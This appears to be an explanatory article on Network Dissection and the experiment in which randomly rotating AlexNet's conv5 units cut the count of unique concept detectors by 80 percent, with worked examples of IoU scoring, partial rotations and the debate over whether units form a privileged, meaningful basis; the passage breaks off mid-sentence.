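# Random Rotation of a Layer's Units and the Drop in Measured Interpretability

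## Units, directions and how Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection is a method for measuring how many units in an image-recognition network match a concept that people have a word for, such as "lamp", "grass" or "red". Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017) and used it to test the common assumption that a single unit carries no more meaning than an arbitrary mixture of units. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and mixed the 256 units of its last convolutional layer by a random rotation. The number of concepts that the layer's units matched fell by 80 percent, although the rotated layer held the same information.

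### A layer's output as a set of vectors

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. Each grid is one output channel, called a unit. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13-by-13 grid. The number at each location depends on a patch of the original image, called the unit's receptive field at that location.

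At each location, the layer outputs a list of 256 numbers, one per unit, which is a vector in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and its value is the vector's coordinate along that axis. Together, the axes form the unit basis, also called the standard, natural or activation basis.

A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's 256 units. The layer's value along a direction is the sum of each unit's value multiplied by its weight. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. The units are therefore 256 of infinitely many directions, and every direction produces a grid of numbers for each image, just as a unit does.

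### What a rotation changes

A rotation replaces the unit axes with the same number of new axes, still at right angles to one another. For example, suppose unit 1 outputs 5 wherever its patch contains a lamp, unit 2 outputs 5 wherever its patch contains grass, and both output 0 otherwise. One possible rotation has 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 as its first new axis and −0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 as its second.

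| Patch contains | Unit 1, unit 2 | Rotated axis 1, rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a lamp | 5, 0 | 3, −4 |
| grass | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |
| both | 5, 5 | 7, −1 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rotation has changed all the non-zero coordinates but not the lengths or angles. The lamp vector still has length 5, because the square root of 3² + 4² is 5. The lamp and grass vectors are still at right angles, because the products of their matching coordinates, 3 × 4 and (−4) × 3, sum to zero.

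The rotation also preserves the information, because it can be reversed exactly. From the rotated lamp vector, 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × (−4) recovers the 5 of unit 1, and 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) recovers the 0 of unit 2. The rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, and multiplying by the transpose of Q reverses it. Any later part of the network that worked on the original values can work on the rotated ones if this reversal is applied first.

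The rotation makes each axis harder to interpret on its own. Before it, a high value of unit 1 meant a lamp. Rotated axis 1 is positive for both lamps and grass and is highest where both are present, while rotated axis 2 is positive only for grass with no lamp beside it. A random rotation of conv5 mixes many more units, giving each new axis 256 weights whose squares add up to 1, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/16 and no single unit dominates.

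### Privileged bases

If a layer only passed weighted sums onward, the choice of axes would be arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with a small network that has no activation function on its hidden layer. Rotating the hidden values in any way, and the weights to match, leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The same paper counts the units of convolutional networks as an example of such a basis.

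The usual reason is the activation function. AlexNet uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and applies to each unit separately. In the example above, ReLU leaves the original lamp vector (5, 0) unchanged. It turns the rotated version (3, −4) into (3, 0), and rotating that back gives (1.8, 2.4), a different vector that now indicates some grass. The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the basis. Other components can also have basis-dependent effects. According to *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), many parts of a model may each privilege their own basis, and these bases may interfere with one another.

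A basis can be privileged in this sense without being meaningful. Even though ReLU acts along the unit axes, a network could spread each concept, such as lamps or grass, over dozens of units and still work. To find out whether units are special in what they represent, and if so, why, we need a measure of how well a unit, or any other direction, matches a concept.

### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment between one unit and one concept, although they expected that a network's inner layers would often represent a concept with several units together. *Net2Vec* (2018) later explored this possibility by examining how fully and exclusively a single unit encodes a concept.

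The concepts come from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five collections of annotated images. It has 1,197 labels, each an English word with at least ten example images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the first paper, breaks the labels down as follows.

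| Category | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | individual pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | individual pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | individual pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376, more than 1,197, presumably because some words fall into two categories (for example, "door" as an object and as a part of a car). One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that the source collection marked "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". An algorithm assigned the colour names, and the other labels came with the source collections.

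### From activations to a mask

The method runs every Broden image through the network, without further training, and records each unit's grid of values. It then treats each grid as an outline of a concept in the image and checks how accurate the outline is.

For that it must turn graded values into a yes-or-no answer at each point. Network Dissection does so with an activation threshold T, set for each unit separately so that

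P(a > T) = 0.005,

where a is the unit's value at a location and the probability runs over all locations in all Broden images. The unit exceeds its own T at only 0.5 percent of locations. On conv5's grid of 169 locations this comes to a little under one location per image on average, though in practice a unit may stay below T in most images and exceed it at many locations in a few. Because T follows the unit's own distribution, a unit with generally small values is at no disadvantage against one with large values.

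The grid is much coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges it to their resolution. It places each grid point at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the values between points by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest points. The unit's mask for that image is the area where the enlarged grid is at least T.

### From a mask to a score

The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU. Write M(x) for the unit's mask in image x and L(x) for the area that carries the concept's label. Then

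IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels. The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both areas, the denominator those that lie in at least one. An IoU of 1 would mean that the mask and the labelled area coincide in every image; 0 would mean that they never touch. The sums come before the division, so the result is one figure for the whole dataset and not an average of per-image scores. They run only over images that have some label of the concept's category, since a close-up of fabric in which nobody annotated objects is no evidence about lamps.

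A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This detection cut-off is the same for all units and concepts. It is easy to confuse with the activation threshold, which is the output level that decides which pixels belong to a unit's mask and which differs from unit to unit. In the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, the setting called THRESHOLD, with a default of 0.04, is the detection cut-off, while the activation threshold is calculated from the setting called QUANTILE, with a default of 0.005. When the group revised the method in 2020, it raised the quantile to 0.01 and kept the detection cut-off at 0.04.

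### One unit and one concept, worked through

In a made-up dataset of six images, each 100 by 100 pixels, a unit with a 10 by 10 grid has 600 locations, and 0.5 percent of them is three. If the unit's four highest values are 9.1, 8.4, 7.7 and 6.9, then exactly three locations are above an activation threshold of T = 7. After enlargement, these locations become patches of 120, 80 and 60 pixels, each in a different image. The unit is being scored for the concept "lamp".

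| Image | Lamp pixels | Mask pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, living room with a lamp | 300 | 120 | 90 | 330 |
| 2, bedroom with a lamp | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3, street with a bright window | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 and 5, no lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, fabric, no object labels | – | 60 | left out | left out |
| Sum | | | 90 | 610 |

The IoU is 90 / 610, or about 0.15. This is well above the detection cut-off, even though the unit's mask covers none of one lamp and less than a third of the other, and wrongly includes a window.

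The same unit can also be scored against "yellow". Every pixel has a colour label, so all six images count and the mask has 260 pixels. If 6,000 pixels in the dataset are yellow and 180 of them lie in the mask, the IoU is 180 / (6,000 + 260 − 180), or about 0.03. More than two thirds of the mask is yellow, but the mask is too small to cover much of such a common colour, so the unit does not count as a detector of yellow.

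Real scores lie in a similar range. The project page for *Network Dissection* shows thirty selected units from three larger networks, with IoU values from 0.058 to 0.293. Even these selected units overlap their concepts only partly, and a unit near the 0.04 cut-off counts as a detector despite a much looser match. The cut-off is a convention. Bau, Zhou and colleagues report that other values change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single count.

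### Unique detectors

A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, and Network Dissection then keeps only the label with the highest IoU. If the unit above also scored 0.06 for "shade", it would still count as a lamp detector and nothing else. (A sample plotting script in the released code is less strict and counts such a unit once in each category where it passes.)

A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. For example, a layer might have five units whose best labels are lamp (0.15), lamp (0.09), grass (0.07), road (0.045) and dog (0.03). The dog unit's score is too low to make it a detector. The other four units are detectors, but the two lamp units count only once, so the layer has three unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues prefer this count because it reflects the diversity of the concepts in a layer.

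In 2017, Bau and colleagues used paid raters to check whether the labels made sense to people. Each rater saw fifteen images with the unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written description, 194 of the 256 in conv5. For these, raters accepted 71 percent of the labels from Network Dissection and 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited stock of colours and textures. The labels are therefore most trustworthy in conv5, the layer that the rotation experiment uses.

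The procedure can score any direction in a layer, not only a unit. Each direction has a grid of values, which gives it an activation threshold, a mask and an IoU with each of the 1,197 concepts. One can therefore rotate a layer, treat its 256 new axes as units, and count unique detectors by the same rules.

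## The rotation experiment and its results

Many units of a trained network match a concept that people can name. Bau and colleagues designed the rotation experiment to decide between two explanations for this.

According to the any-direction hypothesis, most directions in a layer match some concept. If so, many units match concepts only because units are directions, and any other set of axes would match concepts just as well. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption because earlier work had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

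According to the special-basis hypothesis, directions that match concepts are rare, but many units match concepts because training has aligned the unit basis with the factors that explain the images.

The hypotheses predict different results for a rotated layer. In the lamp-and-grass example, rotated axis 1 was highest where a patch contained both lamps and grass. If the any-direction hypothesis is right, such an axis will probably match a concept of its own, perhaps "garden". Rotating a whole layer should then change which concepts the axes match but leave the number of unique detectors about the same. If the special-basis hypothesis is right, most rotated axes should match no concept, and the number of unique detectors should fall.

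A fall in measured interpretability would show that the unit axes score differently from typical directions, but not that training made them different, so it would confirm only part of the special-basis hypothesis.

### Drawing the rotation

Bau and colleagues used the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories. They drew the rotation Q uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space.

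The researchers chose a rotation over an arbitrary random mixture to avoid problems of conditioning and degeneracy. An arbitrary random matrix stretches some directions and nearly flattens others, which makes information along the flattened directions hard to recover. Measured interpretability could then drop because information was lost. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, which rules out that explanation.

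To draw Q, they filled a 256-by-256 matrix with independent, normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram-Schmidt procedure to its columns:

1. Divide column 1 by its length, so that its new length is 1.
2. Subtract from column 2 the part that points along column 1, and divide what remains by its length.
3. Treat every further column in the same way, subtracting the parts that point along any of the finished columns.

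For example, suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has the columns (3, −4) and (2, 1). Column 1 has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, −0.8). The part of column 2 that points along this direction is 0.4 × (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting that part from column 2 leaves (1.76, 1.32), which has length 2.2, and dividing by 2.2 gives (0.8, 0.6). The two finished columns form the rotation from the lamp-and-grass example, whose rows are the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

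The result is uniform because a column of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, and the procedure does not bias the direction. Standard software for this step can flip the signs of some columns by a fixed rule, which would make the result non-uniform, so the code that Bau and colleagues released corrects the signs. If the result is a mirror image rather than a rotation, the code also reverses the sign of one row.

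Each row of Q holds the weights of one new axis. Based on the normal distribution, the largest weight is typically about 0.19 in a single row and about 0.28 across all 65,536 weights in the matrix. Even an axis with a weight of 0.28 on one unit has 92 percent of its squared weight on the others, so no new axis is close to matching a single unit.

### Before or after the ReLU

The experiment leaves the network unchanged. The released code runs each image through the original AlexNet, multiplies the 256 values at each location of conv5 by Q, and stores the results as 256 grids. Network Dissection then scores each grid as if it were the output of one unit.

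It matters whether the code multiplies the values from before or after the ReLU, since ReLU sets negative values to zero. The published descriptions of the experiment do not specify this, but the code gives a strong hint. It runs the network in a software package called Caffe, then reads the values stored under the name "conv5". The Caffe demonstration notebook *filter visualization* lists the stored outputs of a similar reference network. The list has entries for the convolution, pooling and normalisation steps but none for the ReLU steps, which suggests that each ReLU overwrites the output of its convolution. If the Places205 network does the same, which is not documented, "conv5" contains the values from after the ReLU.

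If it is correct, the original units never have negative values, while the rotated axes have both positive and negative ones. In the lamp-and-grass example, the lamp vector (5, 0) has a value of −4 on rotated axis 2. The code applies no second ReLU after the rotation, so negative values remain in the stored grids, but they cannot enter a mask as long as the activation threshold is above zero.

### Partial rotations

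Bau and colleagues also tested partial rotations between the original axes and the fully rotated ones. They used fractional powers of the rotation, Q^α, where the rotation size α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q).

In two dimensions, Q rotates by some angle, and Q^α rotates by α times that angle. The rotation in the lamp-and-grass example is 53 degrees, so α = 0.5 gives a rotation of about 27 degrees. The first new axis is then 0.89 × unit 1 + 0.45 × unit 2.

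A random rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 such turns, each in its own plane, with all the planes at right angles to one another. The planes generally do not line up with the units, so each turn mixes many units at once. A standard matrix method, the Schur decomposition, finds the planes and angles by writing Q as

Q = W T Wᵀ,

where the columns of W span the planes and T contains a 2-by-2 block for each turn, with angles θ₁ to θ₁₂₈. To form Q^α, the code multiplies every angle by α and puts the matrix back together. As α grows from 0 to 1, the axes move along the shortest path from their original positions to their fully rotated ones. Bau and colleagues measured the count at α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

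### How far a partial rotation moves a unit

The overlap between a unit's old and new axes is a more direct measure of how much of the unit survives than the size of the rotation. This overlap is the weight that the new axis gives to the old unit. It is 1 if the axis has not moved and 0 if the new axis is at right angles to the old one. A short calculation gives the average overlap from the angles, but that calculation is not part of the published experiment.

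Let sᵢⱼ be the share of unit i's axis that lies in plane j, measured in squared length, so that a unit's shares add up to 1. A turn by αθⱼ preserves the fraction cos(αθⱼ) of the part in plane j. The overlap for unit i is therefore

Σⱼ sᵢⱼ cos(αθⱼ).

Averaged over all units, every plane has the same share, 1/128. The average overlap is then simply the average of cos(αθⱼ) over the 128 planes. In a large random rotation, the angles spread almost evenly between 0 and π (180 degrees), so an integral gives a close approximation:

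average overlap ≈ (1/π) ∫₀^π cos(αθ) dθ = sin(πα) / (πα).

This is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5, 0.30 at α = 0.75 and 0 at α = 1. With 256 units, single units typically differ from the average by 0.06 or less. The table lists the calculated values for the rotation sizes in the experiment.

| α | Average overlap with the old unit | Angle from the old axis | Share of squared weight on the old unit | Typical weight on each other unit |
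|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 21° | 88% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 41° | 57% | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 60° | 25% | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 76° | 5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 90° | under 1% | 0.06 |

At α = 0.2, a rotated axis is still essentially one unit, with small contributions from the other 255. At α = 0.6, the original unit still has by far the largest weight, but the other units hold three quarters of the squared weight. By α = 0.8, little of the original unit is left. If concepts align with the unit axes, the number of unique detectors should therefore fall gradually as α increases.

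### The fall in unique detectors

At α = 1, Bau and colleagues found 80 percent fewer unique detectors than in the original layer. Their chart of the intermediate steps shows the count falling as the rotation grows. Under the any-direction hypothesis, the count would stay the same, so they concluded that the result was inconsistent with that hypothesis and consistent with the special-basis hypothesis.

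Bau and colleagues put this more strongly on the project page, where they wrote that interpretability is "not isotropic" (not the same in all directions) and that networks appear to learn decompositions that follow the unit axes. They also cautioned there that it was not yet fully understood whether or how interpretable units are evidence that a network has separated the factors behind its images.

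The full rotation reduced the count to one fifth of its original value. At least by this score, the any-direction hypothesis is therefore wrong about how common matching directions are, but directions other than the unit axes can also pass the detection cut-off.

Besides counting detectors, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best axis of a randomly rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had the higher IoU and its most strongly activating images also fitted the concept better. Heads were an exception. The top images of the best rotated axis looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best unit. A person who looks only at the top few images can therefore judge a rotated axis to be a good head detector even though it matches heads much more loosely across the dataset.

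### Repeated rotations and reordered units

The 2017 conference paper reports the result for a single random rotation. In a class presentation reviewing the paper, Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo objected that the result could depend on which rotation matrix was drawn, and asked for repeated tests with means and standard deviations.

In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment by applying the full rotation ten times to two more AlexNets. One was trained to recognise scenes on Places365 (1.6 million images in 365 categories), and the other to recognise objects on ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). The number of unique detectors dropped in both networks, so the original result is unlikely to have been due to one unusual rotation.

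The drop was larger for the Places365 network because, according to Zhou and colleagues, it had a higher starting point. For example, a hypothetical 80 percent fall would remove 40 detectors from a layer with 50, but only 24 from a layer with 30. The larger drop alone therefore does not show that scene training ties concepts more closely to units.

Crosley and Goo also pointed out that some rotations should not change the count. Their example was a 90-degree turn between two unit axes, which swaps the two units. However, this turn also reverses one of the axes, so that its highest values become its lowest, and the reversed axis would probably stop being a detector. A rotation that moves unit 1 to the place of unit 2, unit 2 to the place of unit 3, and unit 3 to the place of unit 1 reverses no axis. It only reorders the grids of values, so every detector survives and the count stays the same.

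The experiment therefore shows that typical rotations lower the count, not that every rotation does. Exceptions such as rotations that only reorder the units, or nearly do, are so rare that a uniform draw from SO(256) will practically never produce one. The experiment also does not show that the unit basis is the best one. Some carefully chosen set of axes could match as many concepts as the units, or more, and random draws would be very unlikely to find it.

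A layer's total can also hide differences between concepts. In their own small test, Crosley and Goo took a layer's activations for a concept, standardised each unit's values, and calculated the direction along which the activations varied most. For "bird", one unit dominated this direction, as the special-basis hypothesis would suggest. For "train", the direction was a mixture of many units, and none stood out. They called the results mixed. Two concepts are a small sample, and the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best detects a concept. But the "train" case is compatible with the rotation result, because a count of matching units can fall by 80 percent under rotation even if many other concepts never had a unit of their own.

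### Why the rotated layer can give the same outputs

The drop would be less surprising if the rotation had damaged the layer. Bau and colleagues gave a short proof that it had not. Write f(x) for the output of conv5 on an image x, and g for the rest of the network, so that the full network calculates g(f(x)). The rotated layer is r = Qf(x). Now define a new upper part that first reverses the rotation:

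g′(r) = g(Qᵀr).

Since multiplying by Qᵀ undoes Q,

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible image, so it has the same accuracy. But its rotated layer has 80 percent fewer unique detectors.

The rotation has to be reversed before any step that treats units separately. In AlexNet, the next step after conv5 is pool5, a pooling step that shrinks each unit's grid by keeping only the highest value in each neighbourhood. Like ReLU, this gives a different result on rotated values, so the equivalent network needs an extra step that multiplies by Qᵀ before pooling. The proof shows that the rotation preserves all the information, but it doesn't show that the original upper layers could use it in rotated form.

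### The retraining check

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to use a rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, which classified 50.3 percent of scenes correctly, and froze all its layers up to pool5. They gave the three remaining layers, fc6 to fc8, new starting weights and retrained them, once on pool5's ordinary output and once on a randomly rotated version of it.

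| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| After retraining, pool5 unrotated | 51.9% |
| After retraining, pool5 rotated | 51.7% |

Both networks improved on the original by similar amounts, 1.6 and 1.4 percentage points. With one figure for each condition, the 0.2-point gap could easily be chance variation between training runs.

The check is easier to pass than it may sound, because fc6 begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. If weights W work for the unrotated values, then WQᵀ works equally well for the rotated ones, since (WQᵀ)(Qv) = Wv for any vector v. An exactly equivalent solution was therefore certain to exist, and the retraining showed that ordinary training can find one about as good from scratch. The retraining does not test whether the lower layers could have learned equally well in a rotated basis, because their weights were already fixed.

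Bau and colleagues concluded from the equivalence of the two networks that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of a network's ability to tell images apart nor a requirement for it, and that it must be measured separately. They saw a possible parallel in batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. An AlexNet trained on Places205 with this technique reached 50.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 50.0 percent for ordinary versions, but had markedly fewer detectors. Their intuition, which they did not test, was that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect similar to that of a random rotation. This explanation is not obvious, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, whereas a rotation mixes units.

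### Limits of the design

The networks in these rotation tests were all AlexNets, trained on different images but with the same arrangement of layers and the same activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) later extended the test to two newer architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, with mixed results.

The published rotation results also cover only conv5, the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, where objects and parts are most common among the detected concepts. According to a list of result files in the released code, Bau and colleagues ran all five rotation sizes on every convolutional layer. The 80 percent fall in conv5 may not carry over to the early layers, where colours and textures dominate.

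Bau and colleagues did not rotate an untrained network as a control. They ran Network Dissection on an AlexNet with random weights, but the list of result files includes only its unrotated conv5. Rotating it would have been useful because the special-basis hypothesis attributes the alignment to learning. If rotation also lowered the count in an untrained network, something other than training, such as the ReLU or the scoring rule, would have to cause part of the drop.

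The paid raters who checked the labels saw only the original units, not the rotated axes, so the evidence that rotation makes axes less interpretable comes from the IoU score and the five visual comparisons. Human ratings of the rotated axes could have mattered, because the top images and the score disagreed for the head detectors.

The reported 80 percent drop also depends on counting each concept only once. Suppose 40 units of a layer detect 20 different concepts, and after rotation 20 axes still detect concepts, but only 4 different ones. The number of detectors has halved, while the number of unique detectors has fallen by 80 percent. The reported drop could therefore reflect fewer axes that match any concept, less variety among those that do, or both, and it does not show how large either effect is.

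## The view that any direction is as meaningful as a unit

The any-direction hypothesis comes from an experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they compared single units with random directions and saw no difference in how meaningful the two were. In 2017, Bau and colleagues called the hypothesis the prevailing wisdom.

### Top images for units and for random directions

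A common way to interpret a unit is to find the images on which it has its highest values and look for a shared theme. In symbols, one searches a set of images for those that come closest to maximising

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where φ(x) is the layer's vector for image x and eᵢ is the direction of unit i. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum, so the expression is just the value of unit i. If the top images all contain wheels, the researcher concludes that the unit detects wheels.

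Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this method assumes the units are a better set of axes than any other. To check, they replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩. If the units are better axes, these images should look unrelated to one another.

They began with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and used test images that the network had not seen in training. For each of four units and four random directions, they printed a row of top images and described what those images had in common.

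| Four units | Four random directions |
|---|---|
| lower round stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | lower left loop |
| left, upper round stroke | round top stroke |
| diagonal straight stroke | right, upper round stroke |

A reader can't tell from the descriptions which column belongs to the units. Szegedy and colleagues then repeated the comparison on an AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, and again judged that the images in each row shared many properties, for both units and random directions. They concluded that the unit basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, seems to contain most of the meaning.

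They made this judgement by eye, with no score, no outside raters and no rows of randomly chosen images to show how often people see a theme where there is none.

### The case for the view

The experiment still exposes a gap in the usual argument that units are meaningful. Coherent top images are evidence that units are special only if other directions lack them, and few people had checked other directions.

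Szegedy and colleagues also drew a parallel with word vectors, which represent each word as a point in a space. Mikolov and colleagues had found that directions in this space capture relations between words, such as the step from a country to its capital. But the vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything. A layer of an image network might be similar. The parallel is looser for a layer with ReLU, because ReLU treats the unit axes differently from other directions.

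Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar evidence in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they reported that the activations of single neurons (units) and of linear combinations of neurons (directions) can both appear to encode a single, simple concept.

The result may not carry over to AlexNet. BERT applies no activation function such as ReLU to the vectors its layers output, so their coordinates are less likely than the units of conv5 to form a privileged basis.

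A more recent result also suggests that random directions can look interpretable. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's vector from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training has found special directions. The result does not test single random directions, however, because an autoencoder can pick a different small combination of directions for each input.

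### Why a random direction has a theme

A trained layer tends to give similar images similar vectors, so the images form groups in the vector space. Any direction, even one chosen at random, ranks the images along a line, with some group at the far end. Members of that group are close together in the space, so they are also close together on the line, and the top images share whatever the group has in common.

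A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a layer with 256 units holds 100 groups of 100 images each. Each group's centre is 16 from the overall average, and the images in a group are about 4 from their centre, scattered evenly in all directions. Projecting onto a random direction typically shrinks distances by a factor of √256 = 16. Along this direction, the centres therefore have a standard deviation of 1, and the images in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25 around their centre.

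If these positions follow a normal distribution, the furthest of the 100 centres is at about 2.5 on average and the second furthest at about 2.15. The furthest group's ten highest images run from about 3.1 down to 2.8, and the second group's highest image is also at about 2.8. The top ten images will therefore usually come mostly from one group, although nobody chose the direction to detect that group. Another random direction will put another group furthest out.

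The MNIST rows fit this explanation. Two of the unit rows and one of the random rows consist almost entirely of 2s, yet Szegedy and colleagues described them differently, as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", "diagonal straight stroke" and "lower left loop". A handwritten 2 can have all of these. The images show that each direction has its highest values on 2s, but not which stroke it responds to, or whether it responds to any particular stroke.

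For BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues also traced the apparent concepts partly to the geometry of the space in which the model represents text.

### Beyond the top images

A theme in the top images gives little information about the rest of the line. In the example with 100 groups, the second and third groups follow at about 2.15 and 1.95, and they need not resemble the first group or each other. The same concept can also appear in images elsewhere on the line. If the group at the end consists of portraits, the direction may look like a head detector even though images of heads in crowds or on animals have average or negative values.

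The claim that a direction's top images look coherent is thus separate from the claim that the direction detects a concept throughout the dataset. The 2013 experiment tested only the first claim. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that such an analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also addressed the second claim, concluding that the simple concepts in BERT could be spurious because the activations encoded something far more complex. They attributed this to the geometry of the space and to common text datasets, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. As a result, a different group of sentences can appear at the end of the same direction in each dataset.

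The BERT study therefore only partly supports the view that any direction is as meaningful as a unit. Single neurons and combinations of them could both look meaningful, but Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in both cases.

### The best units against the best rotated axes

In AlexNet, units and random directions differ when one looks beyond the images that activate them most. In the workshop slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues quoted the 2013 conclusion, asked whether the concepts they had found in units were real, and compared the units with random combinations of units.

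The extended paper by Zhou and colleagues compares the best units and the best rotated axes side by side for five concepts. The head detector is the most useful case because the results differed for the two claims. The rotated axis had consistent top images but a lower IoU than the unit. The comparison was also generous to the rotated axes. Among 256 random axes, one may well respond most strongly to a group of heads by chance, and picking the best axis for each concept selects such cases.

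A simplified example shows how the top images can hide the difference. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show heads, each direction's mask is its top 100 images, and IoU counts whole images instead of pixels.

| | Heads in the top 10 | Heads in the top 100 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 10 | 80 | 80 / 520 = 0.15 |
| Rotated axis | 10 | 20 | 20 / 580 = 0.03 |

Someone who looks at ten images will call both the unit and the rotated axis head detectors. But over the whole dataset, the unit's score is more than four times as high as the rotated axis's, which falls below the detection cut-off of 0.04.

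The two kinds of evidence differ even more in how much of the dataset they cover. Raters saw the fifteen top images for each unit, about 0.02 percent of Broden's 63,305 images. The activation threshold keeps 0.5 percent of all locations, or about 53,000 grid points for conv5. A direction needs far more than one convenient group of images to match a concept across that many points.

Even for units, having coherent top images seems to be an easier test than matching a Broden label by IoU. Zhou and colleagues counted 114 units that responded to objects among the conv5 units whose human-written descriptions raters accepted. Slides by Zhou and colleagues report that only 81 of the 256 units in the AlexNet trained on Places365 were object detectors by IoU, matching 40 different objects. The figures are not directly comparable, because the networks may have been trained on different images and some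 units may respond to objects that Broden does not label.

A detector does not fully match its concept. The examples in the slides (two mountain units, a car unit and a road unit) have IoU values of only 0.11 to 0.15.

### What remains of the view

The evidence supports the claim that random directions often have coherent top images. For image networks, this evidence comes mostly from the judgement of Szegedy and colleagues, and the BERT study found a similar effect in a language model. If the stronger claim that a typical direction detects a concept throughout the data were also true, a random rotation should not have removed 80 percent of the unique detectors in conv5.

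A defender of this view can reply that the rotated axes match concepts that Broden does not label. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching such a concept will not score well, and the same is true of a rotated axis. This could account for some of the drop in AlexNet. It does not explain the BERT result, where activations that appeared to encode one simple concept turned out to encode something far more complex.

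The statement that meaning lies in the space and not in the units can mean that every direction is meaningful, or only that the meaningful directions need not be units. Nothing above counts against the second, weaker claim. Shi and colleagues note that if a layer stores its features along directions at right angles to one another, but rotated away from the unit axes, single units will respond to several features. The features are then perfectly distinct, but inspecting the units is the wrong way to find them. A random rotation cannot rule this out, because its axes are very unlikely to land on those directions.

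## The view that training aligns concepts with units

Bau and colleagues describe the special-basis hypothesis as the view that "learning converges to a special basis that aligns explanatory factors with individual units". If this is true, a researcher who inspects the units one at a time would see the parts into which the network divides its task.

Bau and colleagues called such a layer disentangled, meaning that its variables match a meaningful breakdown of the problem. They noted that researchers understand why a network learns an efficient code, but not why it would learn a disentangled one. The rotated layer is equivalent to the original, so the network does not need separate lamp and grass units to be accurate.

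The hypothesis does not include a mechanism, but *Toy Models of Superposition* offers one. The activation function that privileges the unit axes can also make features more likely to line up with them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call this idea the privileged basis hypothesis and state it for functionally independent features.

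### Why a linear layer has no preferred axes

Without an activation function, a layer calculates z = Wx + b from its input x, and the next layer calculates Vz. Now take any invertible matrix A, whether a rotation or an arbitrary mixture. Replace W with AW, b with Ab and V with VA⁻¹. The next layer then receives

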